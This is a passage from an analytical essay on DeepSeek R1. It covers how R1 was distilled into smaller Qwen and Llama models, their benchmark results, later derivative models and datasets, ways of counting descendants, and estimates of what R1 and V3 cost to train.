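DeepSeek's form of distillation was ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers. The smaller model, or student, reads a question and its answer one token at a time. At each point the training program looks up the probability p that the student gave to the token that actually comes next, and applies a penalty:

penalty = −ln(p)

If the student gives the right token a probability of 10%, the penalty is 2.30. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, which would be 0.92 at a probability of 40%. Over billions of tokens, the student learns to write like its teacher, including going back to check its work.

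In distillation, a 5,000-token answer gives the student model 5,000 small corrections, whereas in reinforcement learning the whole answer gets one score. The student can also learn from a correct solution without first finding one itself.

Many older forms of distillation train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. This requires access to those probabilities and usually a shared vocabulary. DeepSeek's version needs only text, so it works between unrelated models such as R1 and Llama. Anyone who can collect enough answers with the reasoning included can also use it.

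The training set was the same one that DeepSeek had used in the third stage of R1's own training:

| Subject | Samples | Average length in tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General requests | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

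General requests make up 22% of the samples but only 6% of the text, so the student models trained almost entirely on mathematics and code. DeepSeek had removed reasoning samples that had wrong answers, mixed languages or were hard to read.

Each student went through the set two or three times in batches of 64 samples, or between 25,000 and 38,000 updates. DeepSeek did not then train the students with reinforcement learning, which it noted could improve them substantially, but left that work to others.

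Comparisons between the six distilled models don't isolate the effect of size, because their starting models differed in other ways too. The 1.5B and 7B models began as versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, while the 70B model began as a version of Llama 3.3 that Meta had already tuned for conversation.

### How much of R1's ability the small models kept

DeepSeek's announcement put the 32B and 70B models on par with o1-mini. The scores mostly support this:

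| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
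| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

The two largest distilled models beat o1-mini on four of the five tests. They lost on Codeforces, where the 32B model's rating corresponds to about a 32% chance of beating o1-mini head to head. The 14B model beat o1-mini in mathematics and came within a point of it on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and it runs on a mid-range gaming GPU.

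The 32B student kept 91% of R1's AIME score and 87% of its GPQA score with less than 5% of the parameters. The reduction in arithmetic is much smaller, because the student uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token, while R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters. The student's advantage is that it fits in a single GPU's memory.

DeepSeek calls it remarkable that the 1.5B model outperformed "the best closed-source models". The claim holds only for mathematics, and only against models without reasoning training. The small model scored 28.9 on AIME, while GPT-4o scored 9.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.0. On GPQA's four-choice science questions, where guessing earns about 25%, it scored 33.8, well below GPT-4o's 49.9. It had learned how to work through problems but had little scientific knowledge.

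Someone with weak hardware and plenty of time can get better results from a small distilled model by running it repeatedly. When DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each AIME question from the distilled 7B model and took the most common one, the score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's score for a single answer. If the 7B model's answers are as long as R1's, this takes about twelve times as much arithmetic as running R1 once, but it can be done on a laptop.

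#### The floor on smaller machines

Before R1's release, the best known open reasoning model that fitted on one gaming card was Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. In DeepSeek's tests, the 32B distilled model beat it by 22.6 points on AIME, 15.3 on LiveCodeBench, 7.6 on GPQA and 3.7 on MATH-500. The GPQA gain is doubtful because DeepSeek measured QwQ at 54.5%, while Alibaba had reported 65.2%. On Alibaba's figure, there was no gain in science. The two companies agreed on QwQ's AIME score, so the gain in mathematics is much more certain.

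Epoch AI's general index includes the 70B student:

| Model | ECI, October 2025 table |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, the student's starting model | 127.51 |
| Phi-4 | 130.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 132.34 |
| o1-preview | 134.62 |
| o1-mini, medium and high settings | 135.31 and 136.75 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 136.37 |
| R1 | 137.97 |

Distillation raised the Llama model's score by 8.9 points, closing 85% of its gap with R1. The distilled model also outscored DeepSeek-V3, which is nearly ten times its size.

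For people who could run a 70B model but not V3, the best earlier model with a score was Phi-4, so the floor rose by 6.2 points, slightly more than the 5.6 points for people who could run V3 and R1. On the earlier generous assumption that QwQ-32B-Preview equalled o1-preview, the floor for the 70B group rose by only 1.8 points.

The student's index score may also overstate its general ability, because it was trained almost entirely on mathematics and code, the skills that reasoning benchmarks test. It is probably not as close to R1 at writing or translation.

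### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It compared its 32B student with the model it had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, which outside teams later took as their target:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
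| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Difference | +25.6 | +2.7 | +7.1 | +17.0 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test, with the largest gap on the hardest mathematics. It probably also took much less compute. The reinforcement-learning run had to generate more than five million answers, one token at a time, while distillation only required training on about 800,000 finished answers two or three times.

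This comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which generated the answers used to train the distilled model. It is still fair for everyone except DeepSeek, because outsiders got R1 for free. Even the outside teams that beat DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning score stayed more than 20 points below the distilled model on AIME.

A likely reason for the difference is that distillation can teach a small model solutions it would not have found by itself. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled 7B model solved problems that its base model did not, even when both models had many attempts at each problem.

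The experiment matters for judging open releases because it shows that one strong open model makes many small ones cheap to improve. A developer who publishes a large reasoning model in effect also publishes better versions of any smaller open models that others train on its answers. But a model trained only to imitate a larger one rarely surpasses it. DeepSeek concluded that surpassing existing models may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

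### What one more distilled model costs

DeepSeek didn't publish the cost of training its students, but its other figures are enough for an estimate. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 804,745 samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so two passes cover 8.6 billion tokens and three cover 12.9 billion. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes between 1.65 × 10²¹ and 2.48 × 10²¹ operations.

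An H800 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, but training runs reach only part of this maximum. At 40%, a reasonable assumption for a competent team, one chip does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the whole job takes about 1,150 to 1,700 GPU hours. That costs $2,300 to $3,400 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. A cluster of 64 chips would finish in roughly a day.

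| Assumption | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, 40% of maximum speed | 1,150 | $2,300 |
| Three passes, 40% of maximum speed | 1,700 | $3,400 |
| Three passes, 20% of maximum speed | 3,400 | $6,900 |

The formula leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text, which might add a tenth. It also leaves out staff, failed runs and testing. A team doing this for the first time could easily spend several times as much, but a university group could still afford it.

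Generating the training samples took more compute than training the student did, at about 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at the same rate. DeepSeek needed to generate them only once, since all six students could use the same samples. The six models have 132.5 billion parameters in total, so by the same method, training all six took about 4,700 to 7,100 GPU hours, or $9,500 to $14,200.

An outsider without chips could instead buy the text through DeepSeek's API, where 4.3 billion output tokens cost about $9,400. The total would be higher, because DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and threw away the wrong ones. The same number of tokens from o1 would have cost about $260,000, and the buyer would not have received the reasoning or permission to train a competing model on the answers.

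### What other developers built

#### New versions of the full model

DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid or give official answers to questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as those about Tiananmen Square. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, one of the best-known models built on R1, which it had trained further to answer such questions. Its experts listed about 300 censored topics, and the company trained the model on factual answers to 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity reported that the model's scores in mathematics and reasoning stayed about the same.

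Microsoft followed in April with MAI-DS-R1, trained on about 350,000 examples on topics where R1 had given biased answers or none, and 110,000 safety examples from Tülu 3, an open training set. Microsoft reported that the model answered nearly all the questions R1 had blocked, produced less harmful content and reasoned as well as R1.

Neither model raised the floor for mathematics or programming, but they showed that another company could change R1's behaviour on chosen topics without damaging its reasoning.

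The German consultancy TNG made R1T-Chimera, also from April 2025, without any training. It combined parts of R1's weights with parts of DeepSeek's March update of V3, which is possible because the two models have the same structure. TNG reported that R1T-Chimera did about as well as R1 while writing 40% fewer tokens. This made R1-level ability cheaper to use but added little to it.

#### Datasets made from R1's answers

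DeepSeek had kept its 800,000 samples private, so other groups used R1 to write replacements. OpenThoughts, a collaboration between the start-up Bespoke Labs and several universities, published 114,000 checked examples in late January 2025. It used them to train OpenThinker-32B, which performed close to DeepSeek's 32B distilled model with about a seventh of the data. In the team's tests, OpenThinker-32B scored four points higher on GPQA Diamond and one point higher on MATH-500, but about eleven points lower on AIME 2024.

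Hugging Face's Open-R1 project started with mathematics. Its OpenR1-Math-220k dataset contains about 220,000 problems, each with two to four solutions generated by R1. By May the project also had a set of 350,000 examples covering mathematics, code and science. A 7B model trained on that set scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model in the same tests, but it scored 4.5 points lower on MATH-500. The project had roughly matched DeepSeek's small models using data that anyone could inspect and improve.

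R1 soon lost its place as the preferred teacher. In June 2025, the OpenThoughts team reported the results of more than 1,000 experiments on how to build distillation datasets. Students learned more from QwQ-32B, the finished version of Alibaba's reasoning model, than from R1, even though R1 scored higher on the benchmarks. The team's new 7B model, trained on 1.2 million of QwQ-32B's answers, beat DeepSeek's 7B student by 15 points on AIME 2025. A model's benchmark scores are therefore an imperfect guide to how much others can gain by distilling it.

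#### Models that went further than imitation

DeepScaleR added the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had left out of its distilled models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained the distilled 1.5B model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They saved computing power by limiting answers to 8,000 tokens at first, then raising the limit to 16,000 and 24,000 as the model improved. The run took 3,800 GPU hours on older A100 chips and cost about $4,500.

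The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. The Berkeley team announced that the model had surpassed OpenAI's o1-preview, citing a score of 40.0% for o1-preview. OpenAI's own figure was 44.6%, so it is safer to say that the two models were level, and only in competition mathematics. Still, a model small enough to run on a phone had reached that level five months after o1-preview came out.

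DeepScaleR suggests that distillation can supply what the small models in DeepSeek's failed early experiments had lacked, after which reinforcement learning works well.

Nvidia applied the same combination to a much larger model, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, released in April 2025. It is a slimmed-down version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 253 billion parameters. Nvidia trained it partly on R1's answers and then used reinforcement learning on science questions. It scored 76% on GPQA Diamond, above R1's 71.5%, and it fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. This is the clearest early case of a model built using R1 raising the floor above R1.

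In May 2025, DeepSeek again used distillation, this time from the updated R1 into Alibaba's newer Qwen3-8B. The resulting model scored six points higher than the original R1 on AIME 2024, at 86.0%, but about ten points lower on GPQA. Most of its strength in mathematics came from Alibaba's work, since Qwen3-8B already scored 76% on AIME 2024 before DeepSeek trained it.

### How to count R1's descendants

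Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) credits R1 with turning distillation and adaptation into routine engineering work. The examples from 2025 fit that description, but they don't show how widespread the work became. Measuring that requires counting the derived models, and the total depends heavily on the rules for counting.

The first decision is what makes one model a descendant of another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who makes and uses open models, counts a model as derived if it inherits another's weights. By that rule DeepSeek's six students are not descendants of R1, because their weights came from Qwen and Llama. The rule gives some odd results for the models built with R1's help:

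| Model | Place in a family tree of weights | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Unsloth's compressed R1 | Child of R1 | Access on smaller machines |
| R1 1776 | Child of R1 | Answers on censored topics |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | Child of Qwen2.5-32B | Much better reasoning at its size |
| OpenThinker-32B | Descendant of Qwen2.5-32B | Similar reasoning, with public training data |
| DeepScaleR | Grandchild of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Better mathematics on a laptop |
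| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Descendant of Llama 3.1 405B | Higher science scores than R1 |

The tree lists only the first two under R1, and neither of them reasons better than R1. It lists all four models that improved reasoning at their size or opened up the training data under Alibaba or Meta. Anyone measuring R1's influence therefore also has to search for models trained on its outputs. This is harder because developers don't always name the teacher model, and a dataset may mix answers from several models.

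The next step is to separate derivatives by kind. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) builds family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the tags in which uploaders name a parent model. The trees distinguish fine-tuned models from quantized copies, merges of several models, and adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. In one example, 13 of the 18 direct children of IBM's Granite 3.1 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned, so counting all 18 would give more than three times the number of newly trained models.

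Quantized copies need less memory than the original model, so they can raise the capability floor on small machines, as Unsloth's version of R1 did. They don't help people who could already run the original, and additional copies at the same size don't help anyone.

Duplicates and models that nobody uses can also inflate the count. Lambert and Brand leave out re-uploads in the common formats for home computers and require more than five lifetime downloads, yet they still found a spike in June 2024 that was mostly spam. A higher download minimum would remove far more models, since about half of those on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. The 200 most popular models, or 0.01% of the total, account for almost half of all downloads.

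Counts of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family vary widely. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with the name Qwen. Its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that same month, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba's figure is about twice Hugging Face's, and neither figure measures how many of these models do anything new.

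The Decoder, reporting on data from Stanford, describes a surge of fine-tuned models built on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's work from January 2025, with a peak of nearly 6,000 uploads in April. However, Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024, four months before R1. R1 probably added to the surge, since four of the models DeepSeek distilled from it were Qwen models and many outside projects distilled it into Qwen. But the upload figures can't separate R1's effect from that of Qwen's earlier rise.

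#### Use of R1 and its students in 2026

Lambert and Brand also give total downloads up to 23 May 2026:

| Model | Downloads |
|---|---|
| R1 | 24.8 million |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 24.7 million |
| R1, May 2025 update | 8.8 million |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 4.6 million |

R1 had more downloads than any other model above 250 billion parameters, and the 32B student had almost as many. The other four students were outside the top ten for their sizes, but they could still have been popular, since a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters needed more than 30 million downloads to make the list.

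These totals are much higher than the 1.21 million downloads once shown on R1's page, because Hugging Face's pages show only the previous month's downloads. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated programs, so the totals don't show how many people downloaded a model or how many complete copies they made. If every one of R1's 24.8 million downloads had fetched all 671 gigabytes, Hugging Face would have sent out more than 16 million terabytes for this one model, which is hard to believe. Downloads can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

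Data on paid requests avoids some of these problems. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many hosts, shares monthly figures for its ten most used open models. In June 2025 V3 and R1 handled 75.6% of the tokens, and in January 2026 DeepSeek still had 31.1%. Lambert and Brand infer from this that people used DeepSeek's few large models heavily but did not build a broad family of derivatives on them. This seems right for models that inherit R1's weights, largely because few developers can afford the hardware to retrain 671 billion parameters. But it leaves out the student models trained on R1's answers, where most of the outside improvement took place.

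A derivative raised the floor only if it beat the best earlier open model that runs on the same hardware. Llama-Nemotron Ultra did so on science questions, and DeepScaleR did so on mathematics among models that run on very small machines. R1 1776 did not do so in either subject, and neither would nearly all of the thousands of quantized copies and lightly used fine-tunes that make up most of any count of derivatives.

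## What R1 cost to train

A small model distilled from R1 cost a few thousand dollars to train, but only because DeepSeek had already paid to train R1. Published figures for R1's own cost include $294,000, $6 million and $1.6 billion, and each measures something different. At rental prices, the final training runs behind R1 cost about $5.9 million, and the reasoning training was only 5% of that. Including earlier experiments, the computing probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

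### Four costs with one name

| What the figure covers | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training that turned the base model into R1 | $0.29 million | DeepSeek |
| Final training run of the base model | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| All computing for research, including failed runs and the two items above | Perhaps $17 million to $61 million | Outside estimates |
| Servers that DeepSeek and its parent company own | About $1.6 billion | Outside estimate |

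Adding these rows together would count the hardware twice, because DeepSeek prices its training runs at a rental rate that already covers the cost of the servers' chips. The total would also charge R1 for servers that go on to train other models.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. We can infer very little from these running costs about what either model cost to train.

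### The two final runs

The price of a training run follows from its GPU hours:

cost = number of chips × hours × price per GPU hour

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, then used the same chips for about 80 hours to train R1. It spent another 5,000 GPU hours creating training samples. It assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour:

| Stage | Chips × hours | GPU hours | Cost |
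|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,376 | $202,752 |
| Training samples | – | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 40,960 | $81,920 |
| Total | | 147,336 | $294,672 |

DeepSeek rounds the total to 147,000 GPU hours and $294,000. R1-Zero accounts for more than two thirds of that, and it belongs in the total because R1's first training examples came from R1-Zero's answers. The hours are approximate. DeepSeek gives R1's training time as both 80 hours and "about 4 days", and four full days would add $16,000.

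The total leaves out the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a model of 30 billion parameters.

The base model cost far more. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides its cost as follows, again at $2 per GPU hour:

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
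| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training took 2,048 chips about 54 days. DeepSeek stated plainly that the total excludes "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a system to see how much it mattered.)

The two totals add up to 2,935,000 GPU hours and $5.87 million, and reasoning training makes up 5.0% of that. V3's post-training doesn't strictly belong in the sum, since R1 started from the base model, but removing it lowers the total by only $10,000. Neither table includes the cost of making the early member of the R1 family that helped to train V3.

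The price per hour matters more than any of these details. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a range of $1.50 to $3.00 for similar chips. At those prices, the two runs together cost between $4.4 million and $8.8 million. The 5% share stays the same because both runs are priced at the same rate.

### Whether the hours fit the model

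Many people suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek had understated its costs. Its GPU hours can be checked against the size of the model and the amount of text. Only 37 billion of V3's parameters do any work on a given token, so the formula used earlier for the distilled models gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Spread over 2,664,000 GPU hours, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* puts the chip's maximum at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for the eight-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek mostly used, so the chips ran at about 23% of their maximum speed, which is ordinary. If DeepSeek had used ten times as many GPU hours on the same training, its chips would have run at about 2%, which is hard to believe of a team that put so much work into efficiency.

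Epoch AI found it more puzzling that the run had cost so much. It probably did because a mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips, and each token's data has to travel to the chips holding the experts it needs. By a deliberately pessimistic estimate, one part of this traffic alone would have taken 11 days if DeepSeek had not found ways to shorten it or do it during other work.

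*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million GPU hours for a model like V3, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. But both checks depend on the amount of training text, which outsiders can't verify. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the run would have needed twice the computation. There is no particular reason to suspect this, since the reported count is close to the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

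#### An estimate that DeepSeek's later figures corrected

DeepSeek did not publish the cost of R1's reasoning training until September 2025. Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million. To estimate the computation used, Epoch AI multiplied the number of training steps by the number of answers per step, their average length in tokens and the operations per token. DeepSeek hadn't disclosed the number of answers per step, so Epoch AI used settings from the company's earlier work and warned that this was its biggest source of uncertainty.

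| R1-Zero's training | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Cost | About $1 million | $202,000 |

R1-Zero generated about a hundredth as many answers as Epoch AI had assumed, yet its training cost a fifth as much as the estimate. Longer answers explain some of this difference, since Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens and the true average may have been closer to 8,000. Even at 8,000 tokens, training would have taken only about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which would mean the chips ran at 2% of their maximum speed.

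Epoch AI had dismissed speeds as low as 5% as unrealistic, so its two errors partly offset each other. Low speeds are normal for this kind of training because the model spends much of its time writing answers one token at a time, which chips do inefficiently. Denain and Wu's calculations allow for speeds of 1% to 10%. The GPU hours DeepSeek reported are therefore ample for the training it described, and there is no sign that it understated them.

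### How the figures became the price of R1

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 gave no training cost. The $5.6 million figure that spread that month came from the company's December 2024 report on V3. On 27 January, *DeepSeek’s rise spooks investors, threatens to upend AI* (2025) described R1 and then gave $5.6 million as the cost of DeepSeek's "latest models", crediting the *Wall Street Journal*. McKenna (2025) wrote in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* that DeepSeek said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million. Both the time and the money match V3's pre-training.

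The next day, Channels TV's *Nvidia loses nearly $600bn in value as Chinese AI firm jolts shares* (2025) changed the meaning again, presenting the cost of one successful run as the cost of development. It reported that DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million "developing its model", and compared this with the billions that American companies had put into AI.

Corrections appeared almost at once. McKenna quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who pointed to the costs DeepSeek's own report excluded and said a $6 million run was possible only for a lab that had already spent hundreds of millions on research. The Nightly's *DeepSeek* reported that analysts at the broker Bernstein raised the same doubt.

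The $6 million figure quoted for R1 happens to be close to the combined cost of the two final training runs. The larger error was to treat it as the full cost of developing R1.

Some of the corrections overstated the cost. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* attributed V3's $5.576 million to R1 and then presented $1.6 billion as the "true costs". That figure is an estimate of what DeepSeek's servers cost, and training R1 was only one of their uses.

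The confusion returned in September, when the $294,000 figure appeared in the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* presented it as the full cost of training the model. CTV News, carrying a Reuters report, left out V3 and set the $294,000 beside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. The $294,000 covers only the last 5% of DeepSeek's training cost, while Altman was describing the stage that corresponds to the other 95%. The same report said that R1's training took 80 hours on 512 chips, which accounts for only $82,000 of the total. Most of the rest was spent on R1-Zero.

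ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the figure with a 2024 projection that a future model might cost $100 billion. The two figures cover different stages of training and different generations of models.

Other articles reported the cost correctly. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that the figure excluded the much larger cost of V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said it was in addition to about $6 million for the base model, although the line under the headline still said DeepSeek made the model for $300,000.

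### Experiments and failed runs

DeepSeek has not published its research spending, so outsiders have to estimate it by scaling up from the cost of the final runs. The two ways to do this give overlapping estimates.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that the experiments behind V3 took two to four times as much computing as the model's reported total. That puts the experiments at $11 million to $22 million, or $17 million to $28 million including the reported run. Laboratories test ideas in small runs, perhaps thousands of them, before risking a large one. The multiplier is an informed guess by someone who trains such models. In one of the author's projects, the team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a method, and a published total would include only one of those runs.

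Denain and Wu work from company accounts instead. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in January 2026, and Epoch AI had already estimated OpenAI's. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs and divided it by that spending. Applying their shares to DeepSeek's $5.87 million gives:

| Company | Final runs as a share of research computing | DeepSeek's total at the same share |
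|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $26 million |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $48 million |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $61 million |

Each share has a wide margin of error, and DeepSeek may have been more or less wasteful than these three companies. The shares also cover everything a company released in about a year, so the totals in the last column include only V3 and R1's portion of DeepSeek's research budget. Neither method includes staff costs. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and salaries could easily exceed $10 million a year, according to Interconnects.

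AsiaOne reported in August 2026 that DeepSeek was preparing for a possible share listing, according to its sources. A prospectus as detailed as those from MiniMax and Z.ai would replace much of this guesswork with better figures.

### What DeepSeek owned

The highest estimates come from SemiAnalysis. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They are more confident that the company had spent over $500 million on chips. They refer readers to their commercial model of the chip market for the details, so the estimates are hard to check.

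They believe DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shared with the hedge fund High-Flyer and which were used for trading as well as AI. About 10,000 were H800s, the type that trained V3 and R1, and another 10,000 were H100s. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, because Nvidia designed it to meet American export rules. The rest were apparently H20s, which are less powerful for training, and some of those were still on order. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021, before the export rules existed.

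People often repeated this estimate as 50,000 H100s. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made that claim on television a week before the SemiAnalysis article. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the same in interviews and later corrected himself. The chip model matters because H100s were never legal to export to China, while the H800 was legal until October 2023 and the H20 was still legal in January 2025.

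Whether DeepSeek had any H100s remains in dispute. According to CTV News, American officials said in June 2025 that it had obtained "large volumes" of them after the controls began, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek has acknowledged owning A100s.

The number of chips DeepSeek had is a poor guide to what R1 cost. If it had 20,000 H800s and H100s, they could supply 175 million GPU hours in a year, and the final runs for V3 and R1 used less than 2% of that. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek left the computing for R1 out of its January paper because the figure would reveal a larger stock of chips. The figure released later does not support this suspicion, since R1 used only a quarter as many chips as V3. But a large stock does help explain how DeepSeek had enough computing power for its experiments.

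### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that $5.6 million was about what anyone should have expected one successful run to cost, though many people found it astonishingly cheap.

The cost of training a model of a given quality falls every year as methods and chips improve, and Amodei guessed that it was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Anthropic had trained it seven to ten months before DeepSeek trained V3. At that rate, an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the time of V3. Amodei also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, and thought the difference was worth another factor of two in training cost. On those assumptions, a cost up to eight times lower than Sonnet's would be normal, and Amodei called DeepSeek's "on-trend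 at best".

Amodei concluded that DeepSeek-V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older and had cost a good deal less, though the savings were far smaller than people were claiming. The seven-to-ten-month gap applies to V3, so it doesn't conflict with R1's much shorter lag behind o1. He thought R1 had been very cheap to make once V3 existed, and DeepSeek's later figures confirmed this.

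Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei wrote the essay to defend export controls that hold back Chinese rivals. The argument also depends on a cost that Anthropic has not published exactly. But it can be tested for a range of values. At a fourfold fall per year, costs drop by a factor of 2.7 in eight and a half months, the middle of Amodei's range:

| If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost | On-trend cost of an equally good model | On-trend cost if V3 was worse by a factor of two |
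|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $7.5 million | $3.7 million |
| $30 million | $11.2 million | $5.6 million |
| $50 million | $18.7 million | $9.4 million |

V3's training run cost $5.6 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million and Amodei's judgement of the two models' relative quality was right, V3's cost was exactly on trend. If the models were equally good, V3 cost half as much as the trend predicts.

The result therefore depends heavily on how good V3 was. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, V3 scored 132.3 and the original Sonnet of June 2024 scored 130, which counts against Amodei's factor of two. *Anthropic CEO*, Hugging Face's reply to the essay, objects that the Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was a newer version. If so, Amodei took the model's age from one version and its strengths from another. But Sonnet also did better in Anthropic's internal tests, and public benchmarks tend to overstate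 how good open models are.

V3 probably cost between 50% and 100% of what the trend would predict. Amodei was right that it did not overturn the economics of AI, but calling it "on-trend at best" was a little ungenerous.

### The case that the savings were real

In his essay, Amodei calls V3 the "real innovation" and praises its engineering, particularly how it stores its working memory of earlier text and how far it pushes the mixture-of-experts design.

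The clearest comparison for V3's training cost is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, previously one of the best open models. Willison reports that Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on about the same amount of text. At $2 an hour, that would cost $62 million. V3 scored 2.6 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Nearly all of this saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, which is also 11 times fewer. Cheap electricity, low Chinese wages and hidden subsidies don't affect a comparison of GPU hours. Using fewer parameters per token usually risks making a model worse, but V3 did much better on benchmarks than Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained with about twice as much computing.

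DeepSeek looks far more efficient compared with Meta than with Anthropic because Meta had chosen a conventional design that was expensive to train. The best closed developers were probably already close to DeepSeek's efficiency or ahead of it. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek trailed them by about six months. Patel and colleagues note that leading American laboratories had been using eight-bit training for some time.

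The savings were new for open models, though, and DeepSeek published how it achieved them. Interconnects estimated that only three to five other labs had done many of these things well.

### Comparing like with like

A final run should be compared with another final run, and a yearly budget with another yearly budget. Mixing them changes the answer by a factor of a hundred or more:

| DeepSeek's figure | The other figure | Ratio | Fair comparison? |
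|---|---|---|---|
| V3's run, 2.8 million GPU hours | Llama 3.1 405B's run, 30.8 million GPU hours | 11 | Yes |
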